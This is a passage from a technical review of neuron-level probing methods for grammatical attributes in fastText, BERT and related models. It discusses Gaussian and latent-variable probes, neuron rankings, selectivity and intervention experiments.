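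Minka did not test the posterior mode, but the methods that beat maximum likelihood in his experiment all use a larger variance, and the mode uses a smaller one. His data were Gaussian, unlike BERT's vectors, so the benefit for probing could be smaller, or larger if heavy tails suit the vectors better.

The 2020 study fixed the strength of the prior in advance for all languages and attributes. Sheikh and Coolen (2017), in *Accurate Bayesian Data Classification without Hyperparameter Cross-validation*, derive settings from the data instead. They generalise the same family of priors and choose the hyperparameters that make the observed data most probable, averaged over all means and covariances. Their classifier's accuracy was competitive with the best Bayesian discriminant methods, and it did not require trying many settings on held-out data. In a probe, this method could set a stronger prior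 for Irish plural, which has 177 words, than for English singular, which has almost 56,000.

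## What the Gaussian probe found in fastText and BERT

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used the Gaussian probe to compare fastText with multilingual BERT in 36 languages. About 10 dimensions of the fastText vectors were enough to predict a typical attribute, compared with about 35 of the BERT vectors. They therefore described grammar as focal in fastText, meaning that a small set of dimensions encodes it, and as more dispersed in BERT. The study gives good evidence that a few dimensions encode a lot of grammatical information in both models, but weaker evidence that the models differ, because their vectors have different numbers of dimensions and the result depends on which axes each model uses.

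Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained the fastText vectors for *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, with a separate 300-dimensional model for each language. The BERT vectors have 768 dimensions and come from the last layer of a single model that covers 104 languages. BERT splits many words into pieces, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues averaged the vectors of each word's pieces.

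Most of the 36 languages are European. Twenty-nine are Indo-European, and the ten Slavic languages account for 57 of the 151 combinations of language and attribute. If the averages weight each combination equally, Slavic languages contribute more than a third of the headline result.

### Scores that can only rise

Adding a dimension cannot remove information, but it can lower the probe's estimate, so for any set of dimensions the study reports the best score among its subsets. It calls these scores lower-bound accuracy and lower-bound normalised mutual information. Fifty dimensions have about $10^{15}$ subsets, too many to check, so the score is presumably the best found up to that point in the greedy search.

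The lower-bound score is reasonable as a statement about the vectors, but it hides declines in the probe's performance. Suppose the estimate for case peaks at 0.38 with 20 dimensions and then falls to 0.25 with 50. The lower-bound score stays at 0.38 from 20 dimensions onwards, as it would if the last 30 dimensions contained nothing new. But the probe got worse, so we can't use it to learn what those dimensions contain. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues plot both the raw estimates and the lower bound for case in five randomly selected languages, and the raw estimates do start to fall after a certain number of dimensions.

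They also found that accuracy on the full vector is hardly better than the lower-bound accuracy with 50 dimensions, which is ambiguous in the same way. The other 718 BERT dimensions could be redundant, or the Gaussian probe could handle 768 dimensions badly. Stańczak and colleagues later compared the Gaussian probe with one version of their latent-variable probe on random subsets of BERT dimensions. The newer probe extracted more information in only 50% of cases with 10 dimensions, but in 99% with 250 and in all cases with 500. So the Gaussian probe is competitive on small subsets, but its results on the full vector are weak evidence of redundancy.

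Picking the best of up to 50 test scores also makes the result slightly optimistic, since some of the variation between them is luck. The effect is negligible with thousands of test words, but it could matter a little for Lithuanian case, which has 302.

### Two dimensions, ten and fifty

Averaged over all languages and attributes, the best two fastText dimensions that the search found have a normalised information of 0.306, about twice the figure for BERT. If an attribute has two equally common values and the probe is equally sure of every prediction, 0.306 corresponds to 81% accuracy, and half as much information to 73%. The gap narrows as the search adds dimensions, and with 50 dimensions fastText leads by only 0.053.

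FastText improves little after 10 dimensions, and for some attributes its first two dimensions provide half the information that 50 do. BERT gains substantially from 2 to 10 dimensions and again from 10 to 50. The figures of 10 and 35 are rough readings of where the average curves level off, because the paper sets no numerical threshold for "enough".

The exceptions are the two Indic languages, Hindi and Urdu, where BERT is ahead with only two dimensions. One possible reason is that fastText's Hindi vectors are poor. Grave and colleagues had 1.9 billion words of Hindi web text, compared with 103 billion of Russian, and the Hindi vectors solved 32% of word analogies, compared with an average of 67% over ten languages. But fastText kept its lead in Irish, for which there is almost certainly less text. Hindi grammar may also matter. Many nouns, such as *ghar* ("house"), have the same singular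 form in the two cases the treebank distinguishes, and often only the next word shows which case is meant. FastText gives both uses the same vector, while BERT has access to the next word.

At 50 dimensions, BERT has more information than fastText about animacy, gender and number. The animacy result comes from only six languages, five of them Slavic. For number, sentence context probably helps BERT, because a form like "make" can be singular or plural. But case endings are often ambiguous too, and fastText still does better on case, so context cannot fully explain the results. FastText may do so well on inflection because it builds each word's vector by adding up vectors for short strings of letters, so a suffix contributes to it directly. Having a fixed vector for each form also makes it easier for a probe to memorise words instead of learning the attribute.

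### English tense on a page

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues plot English verbs by their activations on the two most informative dimensions, in separate plots for fastText and BERT. Each verb is a point, coloured by tense, and contour lines show the Gaussians the probe fitted to present and past forms.

In both plots the two tenses form distinct but overlapping clouds, which are more clearly separated in fastText. Unlike an NMI score, the plots show roughly where the probe would draw its boundary, how many verbs would fall on the wrong side, and whether the clouds have the elliptical shape the probe assumes. They cannot show how BERT catches up, because that happens from the third dimension onward. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues report similar patterns for other attributes.

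### Informative dimensions with the wrong shape

Another plot in the paper shows what happens when the clouds are not elliptical. Two fastText dimensions are informative about number in Portuguese, but the words do not form anything like a Gaussian cloud on them, and the Gaussian probe did not favour this pair. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found it only by fitting a different model, a mixture of Gaussian and Cauchy distributions. (A Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails, so it tolerates extreme values.)

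The probe can miss a neuron that perfectly predicts number. Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to −1 or +1 for singular words, half the time each. For plural words, it is close to 0 half the time and close to −1.41 or +1.41 a quarter of the time each. The activation is then enough to tell whether any word is singular or plural. But the activations for singular and plural words both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the probe fits the same Gaussian to each and estimates that the neuron carries zero information about number.

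A Gaussian probe that fits badly understates the information in a representation, so its scores are lower bounds. The study can therefore still claim that two fastText dimensions hold at least 0.306 on average. It can also claim that fastText needs at most a certain number of dimensions to reach a given score, since a better probe might need fewer. The comparison between models is less certain because it compares two lower bounds. BERT's two-dimensional score is half of fastText's either because its dimensions hold less information or because they fit a Gaussian worse, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

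Karwa and Singh (2025) dropped the Gaussian assumption in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*. They built 1,000 sentence pairs for each of several properties, such as "The river flows swiftly" and "The river flowed swiftly" for tense. They ranked the dimensions of averaged sentence vectors with a score based mostly on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not require Gaussian data. They then added dimensions from the top of the ranking until a logistic classifier came within 5% of its accuracy on the full vector. For tense, the classifier reached 94% accuracy with BERT and 96% with GPT-2, compared with 50% and 57% on unrelated sentence pairs. This supports the view that a subset of dimensions can be enough. However, the Wilcoxon test considers each dimension separately, so the ranking can miss dimensions that are informative only in combination.

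### Three hundred dimensions against 768

FastText would look more focal than BERT even if neither model tended to align grammatical information with individual axes, because fastText vectors have fewer dimensions. Ten dimensions are 3.3% of a fastText vector, and 35 are 4.6% of a BERT vector, so a 3.5-fold difference in the number of dimensions is a 1.4-fold difference in proportion.

A simple model shows how much the number of dimensions could matter. Suppose the average vectors for two values differ by the same total amount in fastText and BERT, the difference points in a random direction, and every coordinate has equal, independent noise. The information in a set of coordinates then depends on its share of the squared difference. The best two coordinates hold about 6% of it in fastText's 300 dimensions, but only about 3% in BERT's 768. If 6% gives a normalised information of 0.306, 3%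 gives about 0.16, which is close to what the study found for BERT. By the same reasoning, 10 dimensions of fastText correspond to 26 of BERT, so the number of dimensions would account for most of the gap between 10 and 35.

The model does not fully fit the real vectors. It predicts that fastText's score would climb from about 0.7 at 10 dimensions to nearly 1 at 50, but the actual curve is almost flat over that range. This could mean that fastText does concentrate grammar in a few coordinates, that the probe fails on larger subsets, or that the remaining uncertainty comes from ambiguous word forms, which no number of fastText dimensions can resolve.

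Vector length also affects how well the probe fits, because the prior shrinks the variances of rare values more in longer vectors. For Arabic passive verbs, the published equations imply variances 0.60 times the true ones in fastText and 0.37 times in BERT. This puts BERT at a further disadvantage unrelated to where it encodes grammar.

### Whether the axes mean anything

Suppose every vector $h$ is replaced by $Qh$, where $Q$ is a rotation. No information is lost, because the rotation can be undone. A Gaussian probe fitted by maximum likelihood also makes the same predictions on the full vector, because its means become $Q\mu_v$, its covariance matrices become $Q\Sigma_v Q^\top$, and every distance $q_v(h)$ stays the same. But each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones, so dimension selection can give a completely different answer.

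Suppose singular and plural words differ on average by 2 units on the first of two coordinates and not at all on the second, with a noise variance of 1 on both. The first coordinate alone is enough to classify a word correctly 84% of the time. After a 45-degree rotation, the averages differ by 1.41 on each coordinate. Either coordinate alone now gives 76% accuracy, and using both gives 84%. The rotation has changed grammatical number from focal to dispersed, although nothing about the words has changed.

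So the words "focal" and "dispersed" describe a model only if its axes are special in some way, and for many word vectors they are not. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) showed that the training objectives of word2vec and GloVe depend only on products of word vectors and context vectors. Multiplying all word vectors by any invertible matrix and undoing this in the context vectors therefore gives an equally good solution. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) makes the same point about the skip-gram version of word2vec.

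The fastText vectors in the 2020 study are different. Grave and colleagues trained them to predict a missing word from its neighbours, and gave each neighbouring position $i$ its own vector of weights $c_i$. The model represents the context as

$$\sum_i c_i \odot u_{w_i},$$

where $u_{w_i}$ is the vector of the word at position $i$ and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A rotation generally changes this model's predictions, because it mixes coordinates that have different weights. Only coordinates whose weights match at every position can rotate freely among themselves. The training objective thus gives at least some of fastText's axes a meaning.

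In *When FastText Pays Attention*, Novotný, Štefánik and colleagues (2021) trained their own version of the model on English Wikipedia and examined what these weights learn. In 76 of the 300 coordinates, the weights emphasised the one or two words just before or just after the missing word. The coordinates for preceding words were most active for words like "in" and "for", and those for following words were most active for words like "ago" and "else". A larger group of coordinates put more weight on distant words that indicate the topic, such as "finance" and "sports". Neighbouring words carry much of the grammar in English, so this split might explain why fastText looks focal. They did not test whether number or tense is encoded in those 76 coordinates, and they studied only English.

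Theory suggests that the axes of the representations in transformers like BERT are arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain that each layer uses matrices to read from and write to a shared running vector, the residual stream. If you rotated this vector and adjusted the matrices to match, the model would behave identically. Yet in a model with 200 million parameters, they found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had extreme values, which random axes would not produce. When they randomly rotated the activations, the extreme values disappeared.

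Elhage and colleagues ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes, and suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update for each parameter separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained a small language model with plain stochastic gradient descent instead, and its axes were no longer special. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains that Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient separately, so rotating the gradient before squaring gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. Singh trained copies of a transformer that were identical except for a rotation inside the attention heads. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam.

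Google trained BERT with Adam, so its axes may be special too, but the extreme values are not good evidence of this for the vectors Torroba Hennigen and colleagues probed. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, examined the last layer of multilingual BERT in six languages and found no major outlier dimensions. No dimension in the multilingual model accounts for more than 4.1% of the average cosine similarity between random words, whereas one dimension in English BERT accounts for 38.5%.

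de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested directly whether a model's own coordinates line up with linguistic properties better than rotated ones do. They used 12 language models with up to 3 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. For each property, they picked the single coordinate that correlated best with it on one set of inputs and measured the correlation on another. They repeated this after random rotations, and after a rotation that they had optimised for the purpose.

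The models' own coordinates did slightly but consistently better than random ones. On made-up words with correct or incorrect inflectional endings, their correlation was 0.038 higher on average, and it was higher in 11 of the 12 models. On sentence pairs that test syntax, it was 0.018 higher on average, and higher in all 12. The optimised rotation did much better than the models' own coordinates for every model on both tests. In a separate comparison of Pythia models trained from different random seeds, the advantage over random coordinates was close to zero before training and grew during training.

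These tests did not include BERT, and they covered whether an inflection is correct, not whether a word is singular or plural. If BERT is similar, its coordinates are slightly better than arbitrary ones for finding grammar, but far from the best available. Neuron-level results are therefore legitimate but limited, because the 35 dimensions of BERT show how grammar lines up with BERT's own axes. A different set of axes could make the same information look much more concentrated.

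An attribute with two values could even fit in one dimension. A linear probe for such an attribute uses only a single weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, $w^\top h$. Rotating the space so that $w$ points along an axis puts everything the probe uses into one coordinate. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) applies this idea to word vectors and finds that a couple of rotated dimensions are enough for a good sentiment classifier. Li and Subramani found that linear probes predict inflection well from almost every layer of modern models. For a two-valued attribute such as English number, one well-chosen direction would therefore do as well as a linear probe on the whole vector.

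## The 2021 objections about rankings and about information a model uses

The choice of probe, as well as the model's axes, affects which neurons look important. Until 2021, researchers usually tested a ranking of neurons by giving the top $k$ to the same kind of probe that had produced the ranking and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov raised two objections to this practice in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. First, high accuracy may come from a strong classifier that would do well even with a poor ranking. Second, a model may predict words without using the neurons that encode an attribute, so even a perfect ranking might reveal little about how the model works.

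### Pairing each ranking with two classifiers

Antverg and Belinkov tested every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier, to separate the effect of the ranking from that of the classifier. They took vectors from multilingual BERT and from XLM-R, a similar multilingual model from Facebook. Their data covered 13 attributes, including part of speech, in nine languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Not every language has every attribute, so there were 52 combinations of language and attribute. They used vectors from layers 2, 7 and 12 for each combination, which made 156 settings per model.

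In each setting, Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 neurons in three ways. The Gaussian ranking is the order in which greedy search adds neurons to the Gaussian probe. The linear-weight ranking sorts neurons by their average absolute weight in a linear probe across all values. Antverg and Belinkov adapted it from the procedure of Dalvi and colleagues, which gives each value an equal share of the top places. If one value has ten important neurons and another has only two, splitting the first ten places equally includes three unimportant neurons.

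Mean-difference ranking, which they introduced under the name Probeless, needs no probe at all. It gives neuron $j$ the score

$$r_j = \sum_{v,\,v'} \left|\bar h_{v,j} - \bar h_{v',j}\right|,$$

where $\bar h_{v,j}$ is the neuron's average activation over words with value $v$. Computing it takes only averaging and sorting.

The formula ignores how much a neuron varies. One neuron might average 0 for singular words and 2 for plural words, with a standard deviation of 4, while another averages 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean-difference ranking puts the first neuron ahead. But if singular and plural words are equally common and the activations are Gaussian, a threshold on the first neuron classifies only 60% of words correctly, compared with 84% for the second. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), which looks for neurons that distinguish original prose from AI-generated prose,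 avoids this problem by dividing the difference by the standard deviation. The Gaussian probe can also detect a neuron whose variance differs between grammatical values while its mean stays the same, which neither version of the formula can do.

Antverg and Belinkov used each ranking forwards and in reverse, which put the supposedly least important neurons first. They also included a random ordering, for a total of seven rankings. They trained both classifiers on the top $k$ neurons of each ranking, for $k$ up to 150.

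In almost half of the settings, all the forward rankings beat the random one, and the random one beat all the reversed ones, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes, once $k$ was large enough, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear classifier did with its own top neurons. In other settings, the Gaussian classifier failed quickly as $k$ grew, and its accuracy sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common value. The linear classifier could then beat it using random or reversed neurons. Results for XLM-R were very similar.

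So a researcher who compared the two methods in the usual way, with a different classifier for each, could easily have credited the ranking with an advantage that came from the classifier. The rankings do have some value, though. For all three methods, when Antverg and Belinkov kept the classifier the same, a forward ranking usually beat the random one, which beat the reversed one.

Keeping the classifier the same also allows a fair comparison of the rankings. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but worse for large sets. The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than both. Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian ranking's weakness on large sets to the limits of greedy search and to informative neurons whose activations are far from Gaussian. The result supports the Gaussian probe's choice of its first few dimensions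 more than its choice of later ones.

### Memorising words

The Gaussian classifier's high accuracy also came partly from memorising words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a part-of-speech probe could learn that "walk" is a verb without using any information about its role in the sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how easily a probe can memorise words.

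In a control task, the researcher draws a random label for each word type (distinct word form) and gives that label to every occurrence of the word. If the task is to predict grammatical number, "dog" might be labeled plural and "cats" singular. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

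Hewitt and Liang tested probes for English part of speech on vectors from ELMo, a model that predates BERT:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. The neural network is much better at learning arbitrary labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that the vectors encode part of speech in a general way.

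Antverg and Belinkov found that the linear classifier was more selective than the Gaussian one in every setting once the number of neurons passed a certain point. This is likely because the Gaussian classifier has more parameters, which makes memorising easier. With 10 neurons, the linear classifier has 11 parameters per value and the Gaussian one has 65. With 150 neurons, they have 151 and 11,475. Memorising is especially useful for part of speech, because pronouns, determiners and other function words come from short, fixed lists. In most part-of-speech settings, the Gaussian classifier beat the linear one even when the neuron ranking was random or reversed.

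Selectivity is still a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends it for judging whether a probe's accuracy reflects the property of interest. But Pimentel and colleagues dispute the measure, arguing that control tasks are too unlike natural language and that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve them for every word in the training data.

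Accuracy on a control task also depends on the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the vectors came from a random model instead of a trained one. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave higher part-of-speech tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity is therefore hard to compare between layers or models. But Antverg and Belinkov compared two classifiers on the same vectors, so differences between vectors cannot explain their result.

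They treat memorisation as a fault of the classifier, not the ranking, but the two are hard to separate in the Gaussian method because greedy search ranks neurons by how well the Gaussian classifier predicts validation words. If many of those words also occur in the training data, the search may favour neurons that help identify particular words over neurons that encode the attribute. To prevent memorisation in *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues split their data so that no dictionary form appeared in more than one portion.

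### Changing neurons inside the model

Antverg and Belinkov tested whether a model uses the top-ranked neurons by changing them and looking at the effect on its output. They ran a sentence through the model up to layer 2, 7 or 12 and changed the chosen neurons in the vector of every word that had the attribute. The remaining layers then processed the altered vectors, and the model predicted a word for each position. They hid none of the input words, so the model would normally reproduce them. This test involves no classifier, so the comparison no longer depends on how well a probe memorises.

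They first set the chosen neurons to zero. In most settings they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without making the model's predictions worse. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or "if". With 600 to 700 neurons set to zero, it mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. The choice of ranking made no clear difference, and in some settings a reversed ranking gave better results.

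One possible explanation is that zero can be an ordinary activation. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a group of neurons associated with English had an average activation on English text within about half a standard deviation of zero, and setting them to zero did no detectable damage. Setting them to their average for other languages, about 1.5 standard deviations away, had the full effect. The failure of zeroing in the 2021 experiments is therefore weak evidence that BERT doesn't use the neurons. Researchers now often try several replacements. For example, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) replaces the activations of units inside the feed-forward layers of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models with zero, an average, the activation from a different prompt, or the activation from a prompt chosen for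 the purpose.

Antverg and Belinkov's other intervention shifted each chosen neuron towards a different value of the attribute. To change a word from value $v$ to value $v'$, they applied

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\left(\bar h_{v',j} - \bar h_{v,j}\right).$$

The coefficient $\alpha_j$ was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and decreased to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. Neurons outside the top $k$ stayed the same.

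A successful shift should change only the attribute. Antverg and Belinkov therefore measured the share of predictions with the "correct lemma, wrong value". A lemma is a word's dictionary form. If they change the tense of "makes" and the model predicts "made", the prediction counts because the lemma is still "make" but the tense is different. The prediction "make" would not count, because it is still in the present tense, nor would "prepared", which has a different lemma. They used the software library spaCy to identify lemmas and values, and ran the test only on English, Spanish and French.

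Shifting worked far better than zeroing. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons of the mean-difference ranking made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions had the correct lemma but the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero made only 1% of predictions wrong, and none had the correct lemma but the wrong gender. Forward rankings consistently did better than random ones, and shifting the top neurons of a reversed ranking had no effect on the output.

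As Antverg and Belinkov shifted more neurons, the score rose and then levelled off. The table gives some of the scores for multilingual BERT where they levelled off, with the number of shifted neurons in brackets. A good ranking reaches a high score with few neurons.

| Attribute and layer | Linear-weight | Gaussian | Mean-difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 0.39 (60) | 0.26 (150) | 0.38 (30) |
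| English tense, layer 12 | 0.51 (60) | 0.41 (120) | 0.46 (30) |
| English number, layer 12 | 0.11 (130) | 0.04 (60) | 0.17 (110) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 0.23 (150) | 0.16 (140) | 0.40 (80) |
| French number, layer 12 | 0.07 (110) | 0.11 (150) | 0.33 (120) |

The mean-difference ranking had the highest score in 19 of the 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer in this test, and the linear-weight ranking had the highest in the other five. The result was closer on XLM-R, where mean-difference won 11, linear-weight won eight and the two tied in five. The Gaussian ranking never came first on either model, but it sometimes did on models trained on a single language. In layer 7 of the French model CamemBERT, for example, it scored 0.50 for number with ten neurons, while the other two each scored 0.46.

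The methods thus rank in almost the opposite order from the probing tests. The neurons from which a probe best predicts an attribute are often not the most effective ones for changing it. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded information and used information overlap but are not the same. The experiment supports this general conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that mean-difference ranking is best at finding the neurons a model uses.

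The ranking and the size of the shift depend on the same quantity, which can confound the comparison. For an attribute with two values, mean-difference ranking puts the neurons with the largest gap between the two averages first, and the intervention moves each neuron by a multiple of that gap. No other choice of $k$ neurons would move the vector as far. Some of the ranking's success may therefore come from the larger shift, much as a probe's high accuracy may come from a better classifier. Ruling this out would require repeating the comparison with shifts of equal total size.

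The Gaussian ranking is also at a disadvantage because greedy search skips near-copies of neurons it has already chosen. This is useful for finding a small set of neurons from which a probe can predict grammatical number, but not for changing a word's number. If the next layer averages ten near-identical neurons, changing only one has a tenth of the effect of changing all ten. The Gaussian ranking could include a neuron that BERT uses and still score badly, because the other nine keep their old activations.

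The shifts were also large. A coefficient of 1 would move the average present-tense activation to the average past-tense one, but the top-ranked neuron moved eight times that distance. Antverg and Belinkov chose 8 because smaller coefficients changed the attribute less often and larger ones caused more errors of other kinds. The results show that BERT's output responds to these neurons when they take extreme values, but they are weaker evidence about how much BERT relies on them in ordinary sentences.

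### How far ranking methods agree

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) tried to compare rankings without using classifiers or interventions. They had found that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a ranking. They trained linear classifiers on BERT vectors to distinguish words with a given part-of-speech tag from an equal number of other words. With 100 neurons chosen at random, accuracy averaged 92%, and the best ranking reached only 98%.

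They instead measured how well the methods agree, assuming that a neuron is more likely to be informative if several methods select it. They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Three rank neurons by the weights of a linear probe and differ only in the penalty. Lasso uses only the $\lambda_1$ term, ridge uses only the $\lambda_2$ term, and elastic net uses both, as Dalvi and colleagues did in 2018. The others are the Gaussian ranking, the mean-difference ranking and a method called IoU, which measures the overlap between the words that strongly activate a neuron and the words with the tag.

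For each pair of methods, Fan and colleagues compared the two lists of top neurons by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The table gives each method's average score with the other methods, for part-of-speech tags in BERT. Fan and colleagues averaged these scores over layers 1, 6 and 12 and over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons. The last column converts each score into the approximate number of neurons that two lists of 30 would share.

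| Method | Average overlap | Shared neurons out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference | 0.269 | 13 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 12 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 12 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 9 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 8 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 5 |
| Random | 0.021 | 1 |

The Gaussian ranking agrees least with the others, but the agreement is still well above chance. This is compatible with Antverg and Belinkov's finding that the top 100 neurons of their three rankings overlapped more than chance predicts in every setting. In their data, too, the linear-weight and mean-difference rankings usually overlapped most.

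However, methods can agree on the wrong neurons. Elastic net and lasso shared up to 64% of their top neurons, which is unsurprising for two versions of the same method, and this overlap raises both their scores. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can skew the result, and that a method that correctly found a completely different set of neurons would score badly. But similarity between methods cannot explain why mean-difference ranking, which trains no probe, shared up to 66% of its neurons with elastic net and 55% with lasso.

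The Gaussian ranking's low score is probably due in part to the kinds of differences each method can use. Linear probes and mean-difference ranking mainly favour neurons whose average activation differs between values, whereas the Gaussian probe can also use differences in variance and correlation. Avoiding redundancy may also contribute, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because lasso also tends to keep only one of several correlated neurons and still agrees well with mean-difference. Fan and colleagues see the low score as consistent with Antverg and Belinkov's finding that the Gaussian method memorises, and call for further investigation. Their data alone are not enough to tell whether the Gaussian ranking finds worse neurons or just different ones.

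The layer also matters because the 2020 and 2022 probing studies both used BERT's last layer. Fan and colleagues compared each method's ranking with a combined ranking from all the methods. Elastic net's score fell from 0.544 in layer 6 of BERT to 0.391 in layer 12, while mean-difference fell only from 0.550 to 0.515 and the Gaussian ranking stayed at about 0.18. They suggest that neurons in the last layer are more correlated, which would make the methods less likely to select the same ones.

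Later work has moved towards comparing rankings by intervention. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applies the same three intervention tests, with the same thresholds, to eight ways of scoring neurons and to randomly shuffled groups of neurons. As Antverg and Belinkov recommended, the comparison does not depend on the quality of a classifier.

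### The reply that a probe finds only what is encoded

One could reply to the objection about use that a probe is meant only to show what a representation encodes. In the 2020 study, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues say they look for neurons that "correlate" with linguistic structure. On this reading, they made no claim about how BERT uses those neurons, so the Gaussian ranking's poor results in the interventions do not contradict the study. This reply does not address the objection about rankings, which concerns the encoded information itself.

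*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point. Ryan Cotterell, who also worked on the Gaussian and latent-variable probes, co-wrote it. The paper describes studies like the one from 2020 as agnostic about whether a model uses the encodings they find. If a model uses a property, the property must be extractable from its representations, but being extractable doesn't mean the model uses it.

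Lasri and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the grammatical number encoded in its vectors. They hid the verb in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and had BERT choose between forms such as "goes" and "go". They then trained a linear probe for number, removed the direction it used from the vectors, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover number. Doing this to noun vectors in the early and middle layers made BERT worse at choosing the verb form, so BERT does use a linear encoding of number.

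But BERT uses different encodings for nouns and verbs. Lasri and colleagues found that removing the directions learned from verbs did no harm when applied to nouns, and vice versa. A linear probe trained on nouns and verbs together could predict number almost perfectly, yet removing the directions it learned had little effect at the position of the hidden verb. The probe had found real information about number, but mostly not the information BERT used at that position.

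This matters for dimension selection because Torroba Hennigen and colleagues trained each probe on all words that have the attribute, including both nouns and verbs. Their top neurons for number could mix neurons that matter for nouns with neurons that matter for verbs, in proportions that depend on the treebank. Lasri and colleagues studied directions in English BERT rather than single neurons, so their experiment does not show how large this effect is.

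In newer models, the information that individual neurons encode can also differ from the information the model uses. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks the output coordinates of attention heads by how much each coordinate's activation reduces uncertainty about a label and, separately, by how much setting the coordinate to zero lowers the probability of the correct answer. The two rankings can disagree. Similarly, according to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers typically follow gradient-based rankings with an intervention to check that the top neurons cause the behaviour.

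The reply is sound, but it gives up much of what makes intrinsic probing attractive. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues hoped that small subsets of neurons could help researchers "analyze a network and its decision process". Stańczak and colleagues describe the goal as finding the neurons responsible for encoding a property, and acknowledge a gap between that goal and comparing probes by mutual information, as they do. If a probe finds only encoded information, BERT may use none of the probe's top 50 neurons to handle grammar.

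A model that uses grammatical number must encode it somewhere in the representation, but it need not use the neurons a probe selects. When many neurons carry the information, the model may read it from others that greedy search left out as redundant. Antverg and Belinkov found that Spanish and French encode number in the same neurons, but for the same reason, this does not show that the model processes number in the same way in both languages.

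## The latent-variable probe of 2022

Stańczak and colleagues wanted to keep the main advantage of the Gaussian probe, a single training run that serves every subset of neurons, without assuming that word vectors are Gaussian. Their probe is an ordinary classifier, such as logistic regression. They train it on many subsets of neurons, setting all other activations to zero. A researcher can then give it the activations of any ten BERT neurons, with zeros in the other 758 places, and see how well it predicts. The paper appeared online in January 2022 and in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in June 2023.

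Zeroing dimensions worked badly in the 2018 experiments of Dalvi and colleagues because their probe learned its weights from complete vectors and received incomplete ones only after training. The 2022 probe receives incomplete vectors throughout training, so its weights have to work for them too.

### An average over all subsets

The model treats the subset $C$ as a latent variable, meaning one that affects the prediction but that nobody observes. The probability of a value is then an average over all possible subsets:

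$$p_\theta(v \mid h) = \sum_{C \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}} p(C)\, p_\theta(v \mid h, C), \qquad p(C) = 2^{-d}.$$

Here $p_\theta(v \mid h, C)$ is the classifier's prediction when it receives only the neurons in $C$. The prior $p(C)$ is uniform over subsets. All subsets share one set of weights, so the parameters $\theta$ no longer have the subscript $C$ that they had in the original statement of dimension selection.

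Suppose a vector has only two neurons. The classifier gives the correct value a probability of 0.5 with neither neuron, 0.8 with neuron 1, 0.6 with neuron 2 and 0.9 with both. The model's probability is the average of the four, 0.7. For BERT, the average has $2^{768}$ terms, about $10^{231}$, which is too many for any computer to add up.

### The lower bound

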